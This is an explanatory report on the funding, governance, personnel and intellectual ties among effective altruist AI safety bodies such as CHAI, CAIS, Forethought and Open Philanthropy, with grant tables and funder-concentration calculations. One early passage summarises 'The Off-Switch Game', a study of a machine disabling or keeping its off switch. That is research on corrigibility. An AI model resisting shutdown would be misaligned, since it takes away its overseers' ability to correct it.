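# Organisational ties and career paths among effective altruist AI safety bodies

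## The organisations and the kinds of tie between them

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Much of it developed in a handful of non-profits funded by private donations, and many of the people who founded, staffed and financed them belonged to a movement called effective altruism. Grants, board seats, job moves and shared beliefs connect these people and organisations. Critics see a closed circle, but defenders say any young field looks like this before governments and universities take an interest. They disagree about whether people so closely connected can still reach their conclusions independently.

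### Effective altruism and AI safety

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main coordinating bodies, defines effective altruism as an intellectual project that uses evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others most (quoted in VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk’s xAI*). A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the movement's roots to utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce, and describes its habit of counterfactual reasoning, which values a grant only by the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If ten teams already pursue a line of research, paying for an eleventh may change very little. This reasoning pushes donors, and people choosing careers, towards problems that others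 neglect. Part of the movement also holds to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral aims, which can easily lead to concern about anything that could end human history early.

Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as the study, practice and governance of AI systems so that they stay aligned with human goals and pose no unacceptable threat to human flourishing. Its technical side deals with robustness, security and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). They distinguish it from AI ethics, a neighbouring field with different founders that mainly studies bias, transparency and the power of those who deploy the systems. The two fields share some concerns, such as manipulation and privacy, but AI safety gives much more weight to extreme outcomes, including human extinction. AI safety overlaps only partly with effective altruism,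 since many effective altruists work on global health or farm animals, and some AI safety researchers have never been involved with the movement.

Internal ties matter more in this field than they would elsewhere, for two reasons. The first is that private donors arrived before universities did, so, as Campos and Schiff point out, early funders had to back individuals and teams without degree programmes, credentials or track records to guide them. Personal acquaintance and shared outlook are natural substitutes. The second is that events do little to reveal the field's mistakes. Extinction can happen only once, and if it does not happen, it is hard to say which grant prevented it. Unlike a conservation charity, which can count animals, an AI safety grantmaker has to rely on indirect signs, and its choice of signs depends on a prior theory of where the danger lies. The main safeguard against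 mistakes is therefore other people's judgement.

### How the field took shape

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, originally to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at any mental task. In 2005 its staff shifted their focus to the danger such a system might pose. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to human survival, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. Members of both institutes thought that aligning a very capable machine with human values would be extremely hard, and they expected AI progress to accelerate sharply at some point. Most of them had no background in technical AI research.

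Campos and Schiff describe a shift in influence around 2015, away from MIRI's circle and towards effective altruists who thought the technical problem more tractable and expected AI to improve gradually. They single out the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, under whom Open Philanthropy became the field's main grantmaker. Its money helped sustain MIRI and FHI as well as newer bodies. CHAI, the Forethought Foundation and CAIS, whose histories follow, all date from this second period.

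Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also became one of effective altruism's largest funders. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, unable to repay its customers, and grants that his foundation had promised went unpaid. A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy, so the movement's reputation fell just as public interest in AI risk began to rise. FHI closed in April 2024. MIRI outlived it, but the field's centre had moved elsewhere long before.

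### Three types of organisation, four histories

A research centre employs people to produce findings. A grantmaker decides who receives its own or a donor's money. A movement organisation spreads effective altruism, as the Centre for Effective Altruism does, or guides people's careers, as 80,000 Hours does. These types overlap in practice. CAIS does research but also lends computing power to other researchers, and the Forethought Foundation was a research body inside a movement organisation.

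The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy awarded it a $5.6 million grant that month, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Russell wrote one of CHAI's first papers, *The Off-Switch Game*, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. It models a machine that is unsure what its owner wants. The owner's decision to switch the machine off is evidence of what the owner wants, so the machine has a reason not to disable the switch. CHAI's annual workshops began in May 2017, with the stated aim of turning AI research as a whole towards provably beneficial systems.

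CHAI fits the label "effective altruist" least well of the four. Russell, Dragan and Abbeel had made their names in mainstream AI and robotics, and professors keep their posts when a grant ends. Both points apply less to research staff paid from outside funding. Andrew Critch, who became CHAI's first research scientist in 2018, had been on leave from MIRI to help launch the centre.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a non-profit in San Francisco. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher with a Berkeley doctorate, started it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. It became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *About us* page divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy, and mentions a computing cluster that supports about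 twenty research laboratories. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that more than 90 per cent of CAIS's funding came through Open Philanthropy.

CAIS's links to industry have grown since. In 2023 Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that he got the post after the CAIS newsletter warned that a new Musk company would increase competition and leave less time for safety, and he wrote to a senior employee there to ask how xAI meant to approach the problem. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that by November 2024 he was also advising Scale AI, which labels training data for corporate customers. Devin Kim, whom CAIS appointed to the new post of president in June 2026, had worked at both companies. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) also announced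 a Frontier Security Institute in Washington, led by a former naval officer, to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. As of late 2026, CAIS is expanding, and its newest ties are to companies and the security establishment rather than to effective altruism.

Two separate organisations have been called Forethought. The philosopher William MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research in 2018. According to the EA Forum Wiki, which members of the movement edit, the foundation belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism and was a close partner of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. It worked on longtermism, global catastrophic risk and ways of affecting the long-run future, and ran fellowships for researchers. It shut down in 2024.

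MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought in mid-2024 to study how the world might handle a rapid transition to AI far more capable than people. They used the legal and administrative set-up of the older Forethought Foundation to get started, and say they kept the name after considering about five hundred others, but the team and the agenda are new. Forethought's *About us* page lists fourteen staff, with Dalton as director, and describes a non-profit company in Oxford funded by gifts from unnamed private individuals. A grant or board seat from before 2024 is therefore evidence about the foundation, not the present group.

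Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky founded with Elie Hassenfeld. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017. For most of its history, its employees worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). They investigated causes and recommended grants, most of which Good Ventures funded.

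On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, with Alexander Berger as chief executive. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given more than $4 billion through it, according to its announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025), which presented the new name as an invitation to other donors. Those donors' contributions passed $100 million in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. Its programmes became funds that several donors can join. This may do little to reduce AI safety's dependence on one fortune, because the outside money had gone mostly to global health, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

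The renaming also affects how easily outsiders can trace grants, because each fund now has its own page of featured grants instead of a single shared database. In its early years, Open Philanthropy published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote openly about the possible drawbacks of new hires, but its staff say it stopped doing so as it grew.

### Who counts as an effective altruist

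Outsiders tend to apply the label "effective altruist" broadly. Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, told VentureBeat in 2023 that effective altruism was driving the whole discussion of general AI and existential risk. Several of the people he may have meant reject the label, and Hendrycks has done so most persistently.

The case for counting Dan Hendrycks as an effective altruist rests on his biography. He has said that he became interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours, and his World Economic Forum profile lists an Open Philanthropy fellowship among the sources of support for his research. In 2023 he told the *Boston Globe* that he was never an adherent and that AI safety could stand apart from the movement. In 2024 an EA Forum user described his background and the grants to CAIS in a thread called *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, and asked why he kept denying membership. Hendrycks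 replied as Dan H that he found the effective altruist community on AI risk in the San Francisco Bay Area intellectually unsatisfying, and complained of monoculture, excessive deference and armchair analysis in place of experiment. He wrote that it had long been the only community working on the problem, and that he hoped AI safety would outgrow EA.

Other contributors to *Dan Hendrycks and EA* disagreed about what would settle the matter. One thought that people in Hendrycks's position have some incentive to be disingenuous, but that taking the movement's money proves little, since many people who dislike the movement would accept a grant. Another treated membership as a social identity that a person can accept or refuse. A third objected that Hendrycks was judging the whole movement by one region.

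Hendrycks's distance from effective altruism has since become open opposition. In September 2026 AI Frontiers, which the Center for AI Safety counts among its own platforms, published *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay that a later EA Forum thread, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, credits to him. The essay argues that utilitarians in AI companies, many with roots in effective altruism, might accept human extinction for the sake of a vast population of happy machines, and it calls their influence an insider threat. One of its examples is Davidson of Forethought, who has written that a takeover by a human might be worse than a takeover by AI, though the essay concedes that he was comparing AI with a single human ruler and not with democracy. A wish to avoid an unpopular label could explain the denial of 2023 much better than it explains a full attack on the movement's moral philosophy.

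Coefficient Giving has funded the effective altruism movement for years, and it chooses causes by the usual effective altruist test of importance, neglectedness and tractability. But the announcement of its new name does not contain the words "effective altruism".

### Four kinds of tie

Influence is easier to trace through connections that leave a record than through labels, which people can adopt or drop at will. Four kinds of such connection link these organisations.

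A funding tie exists where one organisation pays for another's work. It runs in one direction and is stronger when it supplies more of the recipient's income. GiveWell has a weak tie to Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, because a cap limits their support to 20 per cent of GiveWell's operating expenses. CAIS had a strong tie to one funder in 2023, when that funder supplied more than 90 per cent of its income.

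A governance tie gives one organisation, or someone who helps run it, formal authority in another. This authority may come from a board seat or from legal ownership, as when the Forethought Foundation was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The holder of this authority can overrule a decision directly, while a funder can do so only by threatening to end its funding.

Two organisations have a personal tie when the same person has founded, worked for or advised both, at the same time or one after the other. People bring their contacts and ways of thinking with them, and sometimes have a reason to please a future employer, but the tie itself gives neither organisation authority over the other.

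Ties of ideas consist of shared concepts, values and standards of evidence. MIRI and FHI spread the terms "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a machine's disposition to let people correct it), and *The Off-Switch Game* studies corrigibility, though not under that name. These ties are the hardest to document. They require no contract, and two people who read the same blog for ten years may share one without ever being in contact.

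The table sets out the ties in the histories above. An empty cell does not rule out a tie of that kind.

| Bodies joined | Money | Governance | People | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and GiveWell | Capped operating support | Joint project until 2017 | Karnofsky | Cost-effectiveness |
| Open Philanthropy and CHAI | Grant at launch, 2016 | | | Concern with advanced AI |
| Open Philanthropy and CAIS | Main funder in 2023 | | | Concern with extreme risk |
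| Open Philanthropy and MIRI | Grants | | | Shared concern, different view of the difficulty |
| MIRI and CHAI | | | Critch | Corrigibility |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and Forethought Foundation | | Legal parent | MacAskill | Longtermism |
| Forethought Foundation and Forethought | | Administrative continuity | MacAskill | Long-run future |
| CAIS and xAI | | | Hendrycks, Kim | |

The table has no row linking CAIS and Forethought, although both belong to the same small field. The best-documented exchange between them is the attack in *Suicidal Compassion* on Davidson's views. Open Philanthropy appears in half the rows, always with an entry under money.

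## Grants from Open Philanthropy to CHAI, CAIS and Forethought

Funding is the easiest of the four ties to trace because the amount and date of a grant are usually published. Open Philanthropy recommended grants totalling about $17.7 million for CHAI between 2016 and 2021, $12.5 million for CAIS within twelve months, and $349,000 for the Forethought Foundation. It is harder to say how much each recipient needed the money. CHAI was part of a large university, whereas CAIS was less than a year old and had about five employees when it received its first grant.

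### How a grant is made

Most grants begin when an investigator on staff picks out a person or organisation, rather than with an application. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then holds a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree that the idea deserves more work, the investigator usually spends one to three months asking what the money would pay for, what could go wrong, and what the recipient would do with a larger or smaller sum. This takes about twenty hours of the recipient's time. The investigator then argues for the grant in a longer write-up, and managers and senior leaders normally decide within two weeks.

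Coefficient calls this decision "conditional approval" because the company that employs most of its staff generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends the grant to another body, which carries out legal checks and gives formal approval. That body may be Good Ventures or one of two large American charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. These charities hold Coefficient's donor-advised funds, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up legal ownership of the money but can still suggest where it should go.

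The payer's approval is close to a formality. Coefficient Giving reports that more than 99.5 per cent of conditionally approved grants have been paid, and that in most of the exceptions the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for American non-profits and 50 days for American universities. The decision is therefore effectively made earlier, when senior leaders read the investigator's write-up. They can refuse, but the investigator has chosen the candidate and gathered the evidence they are judging.

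After paying a grant, Coefficient does not ask for written reports by default, though investigators commonly check in every six months. When a grant eligible for renewal nears its end, staff investigate again, this time concentrating on what the recipient has achieved. Some senior staff can recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard process.

### How far Moskovitz and Tuna decide

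In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Alexander Berger (2024) recalled that in Open Philanthropy's very early days, staff sought approval by emailing Cari Tuna, one of its two main donors. Staff gained more freedom as the organisation grew. Under an older rule, up to 40 per cent of a programme officer's grantmaking could go to projects that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky could imagine supporting if they knew more, even if the case had not persuaded them. Up to 10 per cent could go to projects that did not meet even that standard.

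By 2024 the donors were taking a closer interest again. Berger wrote that input from Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz would now shape some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. He stressed that Open Philanthropy had only ever recommended grants and did not ultimately control the couple's money, though he expected them to keep mostly deferring to staff. Berger was writing publicly about his organisation's funders, so his praise for their restraint is not neutral evidence. His admission that their involvement had grown is more convincing, since it did not help Open Philanthropy look independent.

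Good Ventures has little capacity to investigate grants itself. Its *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 reported $5.9 billion in assets and $321 million in grants paid. Tuna and Moskovitz each averaged an hour a week as unpaid directors, and the foundation listed no employee earning more than $50,000. The couple cannot examine hundreds of recipients in that time, but they can decide larger questions. In late 2022, for example, Berger's staff began preparing a recommendation to them on how to divide their money between global health and catastrophic risks. The donors' views are more likely to affect a research centre through a decision like that than through a veto on its own grant.

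### Kinds of grant and the dependence ratio

A general support grant lets the recipient spend the money on anything within its mission, including rent, and move it from a failing project to a better one. It does not make the funder more likely to renew. A project grant pays for something specific. CAIS received a project grant in February 2023. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* describes it as paying for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to fool it) and competition prizes.

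An exit grant is a final payment that gives the recipient time to find other money or close something down. The funder may still support the recipient's other work. Longterm Wiki's *New Incentives — Exit Grant and Immunizations Pilot* records a Good Ventures grant to New Incentives, a health charity, made when Open Philanthropy was still a partnership with GiveWell. New Incentives received $205,024 to wind down a programme that paid women to give birth in health facilities, and another $163,563 to test payments for vaccinating infants. The exit grant to CAIS was general support, which covered the running costs of the whole organisation.

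The dependence ratio measures how exposed a recipient is to losing its main funder:

dependence ratio = income from the largest funder in a year ÷ total income in that year

An organisation with a ratio of 0.9 has to replace nine-tenths of its income, or cut its spending, if that funder withdraws. The ratio doesn't measure how long the funding will last. A centre with four years left on a grant can withstand a dispute with its funder much more easily than one whose money runs out next spring, even if both have the same ratio.

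The ratio of the main funder's grant to a project's budget can also fall without the recipient becoming more independent. Suppose a funder decides that a project needs $1 million and promises to make up whatever others do not give. If a second donor offers $200,000, the main funder pays $800,000 and the ratio drops from 1 to 0.8, but the budget is still $1 million and the main funder still sets it.

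The table lists the direct grants in date order.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | Graduate and postdoctoral research, over two years |
| January 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
| November 2022 | CAIS | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | CAIS | $1,433,000 | Fellowship, workshop and prizes |
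| April 2023 | CAIS | $4,025,729 | General support |
| April 2023 | Forethought Foundation | about $348,993 | Academic research on global priorities |
| October 2023 | CAIS | $1,866,559 | Exit grant |

### CHAI

CHAI would probably not have opened in 2016 without Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy assessed the plan, Stuart Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, was giving him $1.5 million over ten years. But most of this money was already committed or soon would be, and Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had applied to the US National Science Foundation for a grant of $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the outcome. It knew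 of no other donor likely to give a large sum soon.

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI as much to build a field as to get any particular research result. Staff thought that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of machine learning and draw more researchers into it. They also thought Russell was more focused on the risks that concerned them than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority they knew of. They estimated a 50 per cent chance that, within two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

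Russell expected to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year, rising later to about $7 million a year. Spread evenly, the launch grant came to $1.1 million a year, which was 56 to 74 per cent of the first year's budget but only 16 per cent of the later one. The 2021 renewal, worth about $2.4 million a year, would cover roughly a third of a $7 million budget. These figures are based on what Russell hoped to spend, so the true shares were higher if he raised less. Outsiders cannot check the true shares because CHAI belongs to the University of California and files no tax return of its own.

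More than a million dollars of Open Philanthropy's support reached CHAI indirectly, through grants to other organisations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit, hires people and buys equipment for university researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* records $705,000 from Open Philanthropy for BERI's work with CHAI, including a year of support for machine-learning researchers on BERI's payroll. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $500,000 so that BERI could give CHAI's interns stipends, software and computing power. Open Philanthropy also recorded recommending $17,000 to a publicity firm to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

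The 2021 grant should have run out around January 2026. No renewal has been found, but that is weak evidence that support has ended, because Coefficient now publishes only featured grants. Open Philanthropy was still funding work close to CHAI in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* lists $775,000 in February 2025 for the lab of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding investigators, and mentions a recent grant to BERI for the same work.

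### The Forethought Foundation and Forethought

Open Philanthropy recommended a comparatively small grant of £278,488 to help the Forethought Foundation promote academic research on how to use resources to improve the world as much as possible, especially over the long run. The foundation's parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism, had its own income, so it is hard to tell from the size of this grant how much the foundation depended on Open Philanthropy.

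Forethought, the AI strategy group that followed, began with money from two wealthy donors. In early 2025 it had enough to last until about March 2026 at its size then, and it was seeking another $1 million to $2 million, partly to broaden its sources of funding. With only two donors, the larger must have supplied at least half of its income, so its dependence ratio was then 0.5 or more. Forethought has outlasted the March 2026 date, which means that someone has given more. Because it does not name its individual donors, outsiders cannot calculate its present ratio or find out whether the same people fund other bodies in the field.

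### CAIS and the collapse of FTX

CAIS's first large funder was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX sent it $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to a court filing by the exchange's new management reported in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CAIS in November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt.

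The timing of the CAIS grant is some evidence that it was not a rescue after FTX's collapse. If an investigation takes one to three months, Open Philanthropy's staff were probably already considering CAIS while FTX still looked rich. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had stepped in to help some of the organisations that the collapse had harmed, but he did not name them.

The FTX money also left CAIS with a possible debt. Managers of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover money it gave away before it failed, to repay creditors. FTX's new chief executive, John J. Ray III, wanted CAIS to account for the payments. A phone call in August 2023 and emails in October produced no agreement, so his team went to court on 25 October to get the information. CAIS held $5.9 million in cash at the end of 2022, according to its tax return on Intellispect, a site that republishes charity filings. This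 was less than FTX had paid it, so a successful claim for the full amount could have used up all of that cash.

The estate's deadline for suing recipients was November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the EA Forum. Recipients it had not sued by then were probably safe, unless they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. It is not clear whether CAIS signed one or returned any of the money.

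### Working out the ratio for CAIS

CAIS reported a total income of $6,660,060 for 2022 on its Form 990, the annual tax return for American charities. Open Philanthropy's November 2022 award was equal to 77 per cent of that figure, which seems to confirm that CAIS depended heavily on Open Philanthropy from its first year.

That answer is wrong because the award and the income belong to different years. The award date is when the funder made its decision. The recipient counts the money as income when it arrives or when the funder unconditionally promises to pay, which may be in the following year. Good Ventures' filings can add to the confusion because the funder's financial year runs from July to June, so a payment listed under 2023 could have been made in late 2022.

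CAIS reported $6,658,500 in contributions on its 2022 return. If $6.5 million of this came from FTX, the remaining $158,500 is too little to include Open Philanthropy's grant of $5.16 million. CAIS also reported no grants receivable (money promised but not yet paid), so it had not counted the grant as a promise either. The grant must belong to 2023. FTX was therefore CAIS's largest funder in 2022, with a dependence ratio of about 0.98, and Open Philanthropy supplied little or nothing that year.

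The tax filings of CAIS's funders give a rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's share for 2023. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $9,185,729 from Good Ventures, $1,455,200 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $50,000 from a smaller fund. Good Ventures supplied 86 per cent of this total. But Open Philanthropy also paid grants through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose payment is close to the $1,433,000 award for the fellowship and prizes. That award does not appear among the Good Ventures payments. If the foundation's whole payment was made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, the share rises above 99 per cent.

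Other gifts would lower both figures. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* lists $909,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, but does not date it. If CAIS also received this in 2023, the range becomes 79 to 92 per cent. VentureBeat's figure of more than 90 per cent is therefore plausible, though it depends on counting money that Open Philanthropy directed through other bodies.

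CAIS thus seems to have relied on a single source for most of its income in two consecutive years, with a different source each time. A high ratio in any one year shows how vulnerable an organisation is, but not whether it has a lasting tie to one donor.

### CAIS after the exit grant

Open Philanthropy recommended the exit grant in October 2023 and expected it to cover about a year of operations. The funder gave no reason on its grant page. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had raised its cost-effectiveness bar for catastrophic-risk grants after FTX collapsed, so CAIS may no longer have met it. But in the same article, published five months after the exit grant, he cited CAIS's statement on extinction risk as a sign of what early AI safety funding had achieved. Open Philanthropy may equally have thought that CAIS was now famous enough to raise money elsewhere.

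CAIS did not shrink. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile by a company that sells charity data, puts CAIS's 2024 income at $10.2 million and its operating budget at $7.2 million. The exit grant would have paid for only about a quarter of that budget. Impala states that no funder supplied half or more of the income, and that the largest grant was a little over $1.9 million. If both figures are right, the dependence ratio had fallen to between 0.19 and 0.5. But the claim that no funder supplied half or more comes from a summary Impala generated with ChatGPT, so it needs checking against the tax return.

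Grantable uses funders' filings to trace $2.3 million of this income to eight funders in 2024. The largest was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with about $1.05 million, followed by Georgetown University, which passed on $360,869 from a grant of its own. OpenAI's foundation gave $333,333 for safety research. That is about 3 per cent of the year's income, too little to make CAIS dependent on OpenAI, but it gave CAIS a financial tie to a company whose technology it studies. The remaining $8 million or so may have come from individuals, whose gifts do not appear in these filings, or from funders whose returns were not yet public.

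Impala lists Good Ventures among the funders of CAIS in 2025. This is at least as likely to reflect a delay in reporting the exit grant as renewed funding from Open Philanthropy. That grant fell in Good Ventures' financial year ending in June 2024, and the tax return for that year could easily have reached commercial databases in 2025.

Donor-advised funds are a bigger obstacle, because public filings do not show which donor recommended a particular payment. Impala lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust as major supporters of CAIS, and both hold donor-advised funds for Coefficient and for many unrelated donors. Because Open Philanthropy had announced its exit, most of the new money probably came from other people. But one wealthy donor could have given it through several such funds, in which case CAIS would still depend on a single person even though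 its income appeared to come from many sources.

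## How few funders pay for the field

CAIS found other donors after Open Philanthropy withdrew, while the new Forethought began with only two donors. These examples each concern a single recipient, but funder concentration describes the whole field. It is high when most of the field's money comes from a few sources, whoever receives it.

A field can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose ten donors of equal size each fund a different laboratory. No donor dominates, but every laboratory has a dependence ratio of 1 and may have to close if its donor leaves. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, is closer to the opposite case. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. It could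 probably survive the loss of any one of them, even though one funder is far larger than the field's other donors.

Only a limited number of organisations can be in FAR.AI's position. If one funder supplies 60 per cent of a field's money, it supplies 60 per cent of the recipients' combined income, so some recipients can rely on it for less than that share only if others rely on it for more.

### Measuring concentration

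Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. To calculate it, take each funder's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index, H, equals 1 when a single funder pays for everything, and 1/n when n funders pay equal amounts. Its inverse, 1/H, is called the effective number of funders because it is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration.

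In an invented field, five funders provide 60, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent of the money. The squares of these shares are 0.36, 0.0225, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.405. The effective number of funders is 1/0.405, or about 2.5, so the field is about as concentrated as one with two and a half equal funders.

The largest funder accounts for almost nine-tenths of that index, so new small donors barely change it. If five donors with 1 per cent each replaced the donor with 5 per cent, the effective number of funders would still be about 2.5. If the largest share fell to 40 per cent and the other four funders had 15 per cent each, the effective number would rise to 4.

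The index has two weaknesses that matter for AI safety. It counts two foundations as separate even if both follow the same adviser, and its value depends on which money the calculation includes.

### Open Philanthropy's share

Estimates of Open Philanthropy's share vary widely, mainly because they count different things. A figure of unclear origin, about 60 per cent of "external" funding, circulates online, for example on Longterm Wiki's machine-generated page *Coefficient Giving*. The same page gives a total of $336 million in AI safety grants since 2014, less than Coefficient now says it committed in 2025 alone.

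The best-known estimate by a named person is lower and vaguer. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Benjamin Todd (2024) wrote that, excluding governments and companies, more than half of the field's philanthropic money came from Good Ventures. Todd knew two of the main sources well, having co-founded 80,000 Hours and just helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

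Counting only particular funders gives a higher share. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Open Philanthropy gave about $63.6 million in 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, $4 million. Open Philanthropy supplied 79 per cent of the total from these three, but including other funders would lower that share. A broader table on the same page, which includes government grants and AI companies, puts the field's total at $189 million. Sources other than Open Philanthropy account for $89 million of this, so its share can be at most 53 per cent.

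Coefficient Giving's own figures imply a much lower share. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) put its 2024 commitments at $168 million, more than two and a half times the $63.6 million above. The larger figure covers security and field-building as well as technical safety, and it counts money promised rather than paid. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies total AI safety philanthropy of $450 million to $750 million, of which $168 million is 22 to 37 per cent. The $168 million may leave out some of Coefficient's policy grants, which would make its true share larger.

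Todd's estimate of "more than half" is plausible for money that donors gave specifically to reduce catastrophic AI risk. Under a wider definition that includes more security and policy work, the share could easily be a third. No good evidence supports an exact figure of 60 per cent.

The trend towards concentrated funding is clearer than the exact degree of concentration. Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $24 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, across all its subjects, and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Coefficient's total was about seven times the Fund's in 2024 and ten times in 2025, and was projected to be at least 25 times in 2026.

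Some of the money committed in 2026 will reach recipients in later years. Alexander Berger expected Coefficient to give away about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The other half also has to cover biosecurity and farm animal welfare, so probably less than $1 billion of it can go to AI safety. A single commitment often covers several years. For example, Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years.

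### Government money

A dataset from July 2026, however, seems to show that the field's funding has broadened. It lists 323 events in the history of AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, including 79 itemised grants worth about $764 million. Its author concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, turning a field with one main donor into an international and increasingly governmental one.

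The dataset makes it possible to calculate the effective number of funders. It has two totals for Open Philanthropy, $177 million from itemised grants and a more complete figure of about $305 million from its annual totals for technical safety up to 2024. The table shows how much the result depends on which total is used and on whether governments count as funders.

| Money included | Open Philanthropy's share | Effective number of funders |
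|---|---|---|
| All itemised grants | 23% | 6.7 |
| All grants, with Open Philanthropy's annual totals | 34% | 5.3 |
| Itemised grants from philanthropies only | 43% | 3.2 |
| Philanthropies only, with Open Philanthropy's annual totals | 56% | 2.6 |

In the most complete count of philanthropic funding, one funder provides more than half the money and the effective number of funders is about 2.5, much as in the invented example. The funding may be even more concentrated than this, because the entries for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include grants outside AI safety. Adding governments doubles the effective number, so the result depends heavily on what the government entries contain.

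The dataset comes with warnings that many of its figures are announced programme budgets rather than money already paid, and that its far more detailed coverage of recent years makes recent growth look steeper. It also records recipients only in free text, so it can show how concentrated the field is but not how much any one organisation depends on a funder.

The claim that governments overtook philanthropy looks doubtful given Coefficient's later figures. The dataset's government entries total about $339 million, and Coefficient says it committed more than that in 2025 alone. The comparison is rough because both sides include multi-year promises, but the dataset has no annual total for Coefficient after 2024, so it misses most of Coefficient's recent growth.

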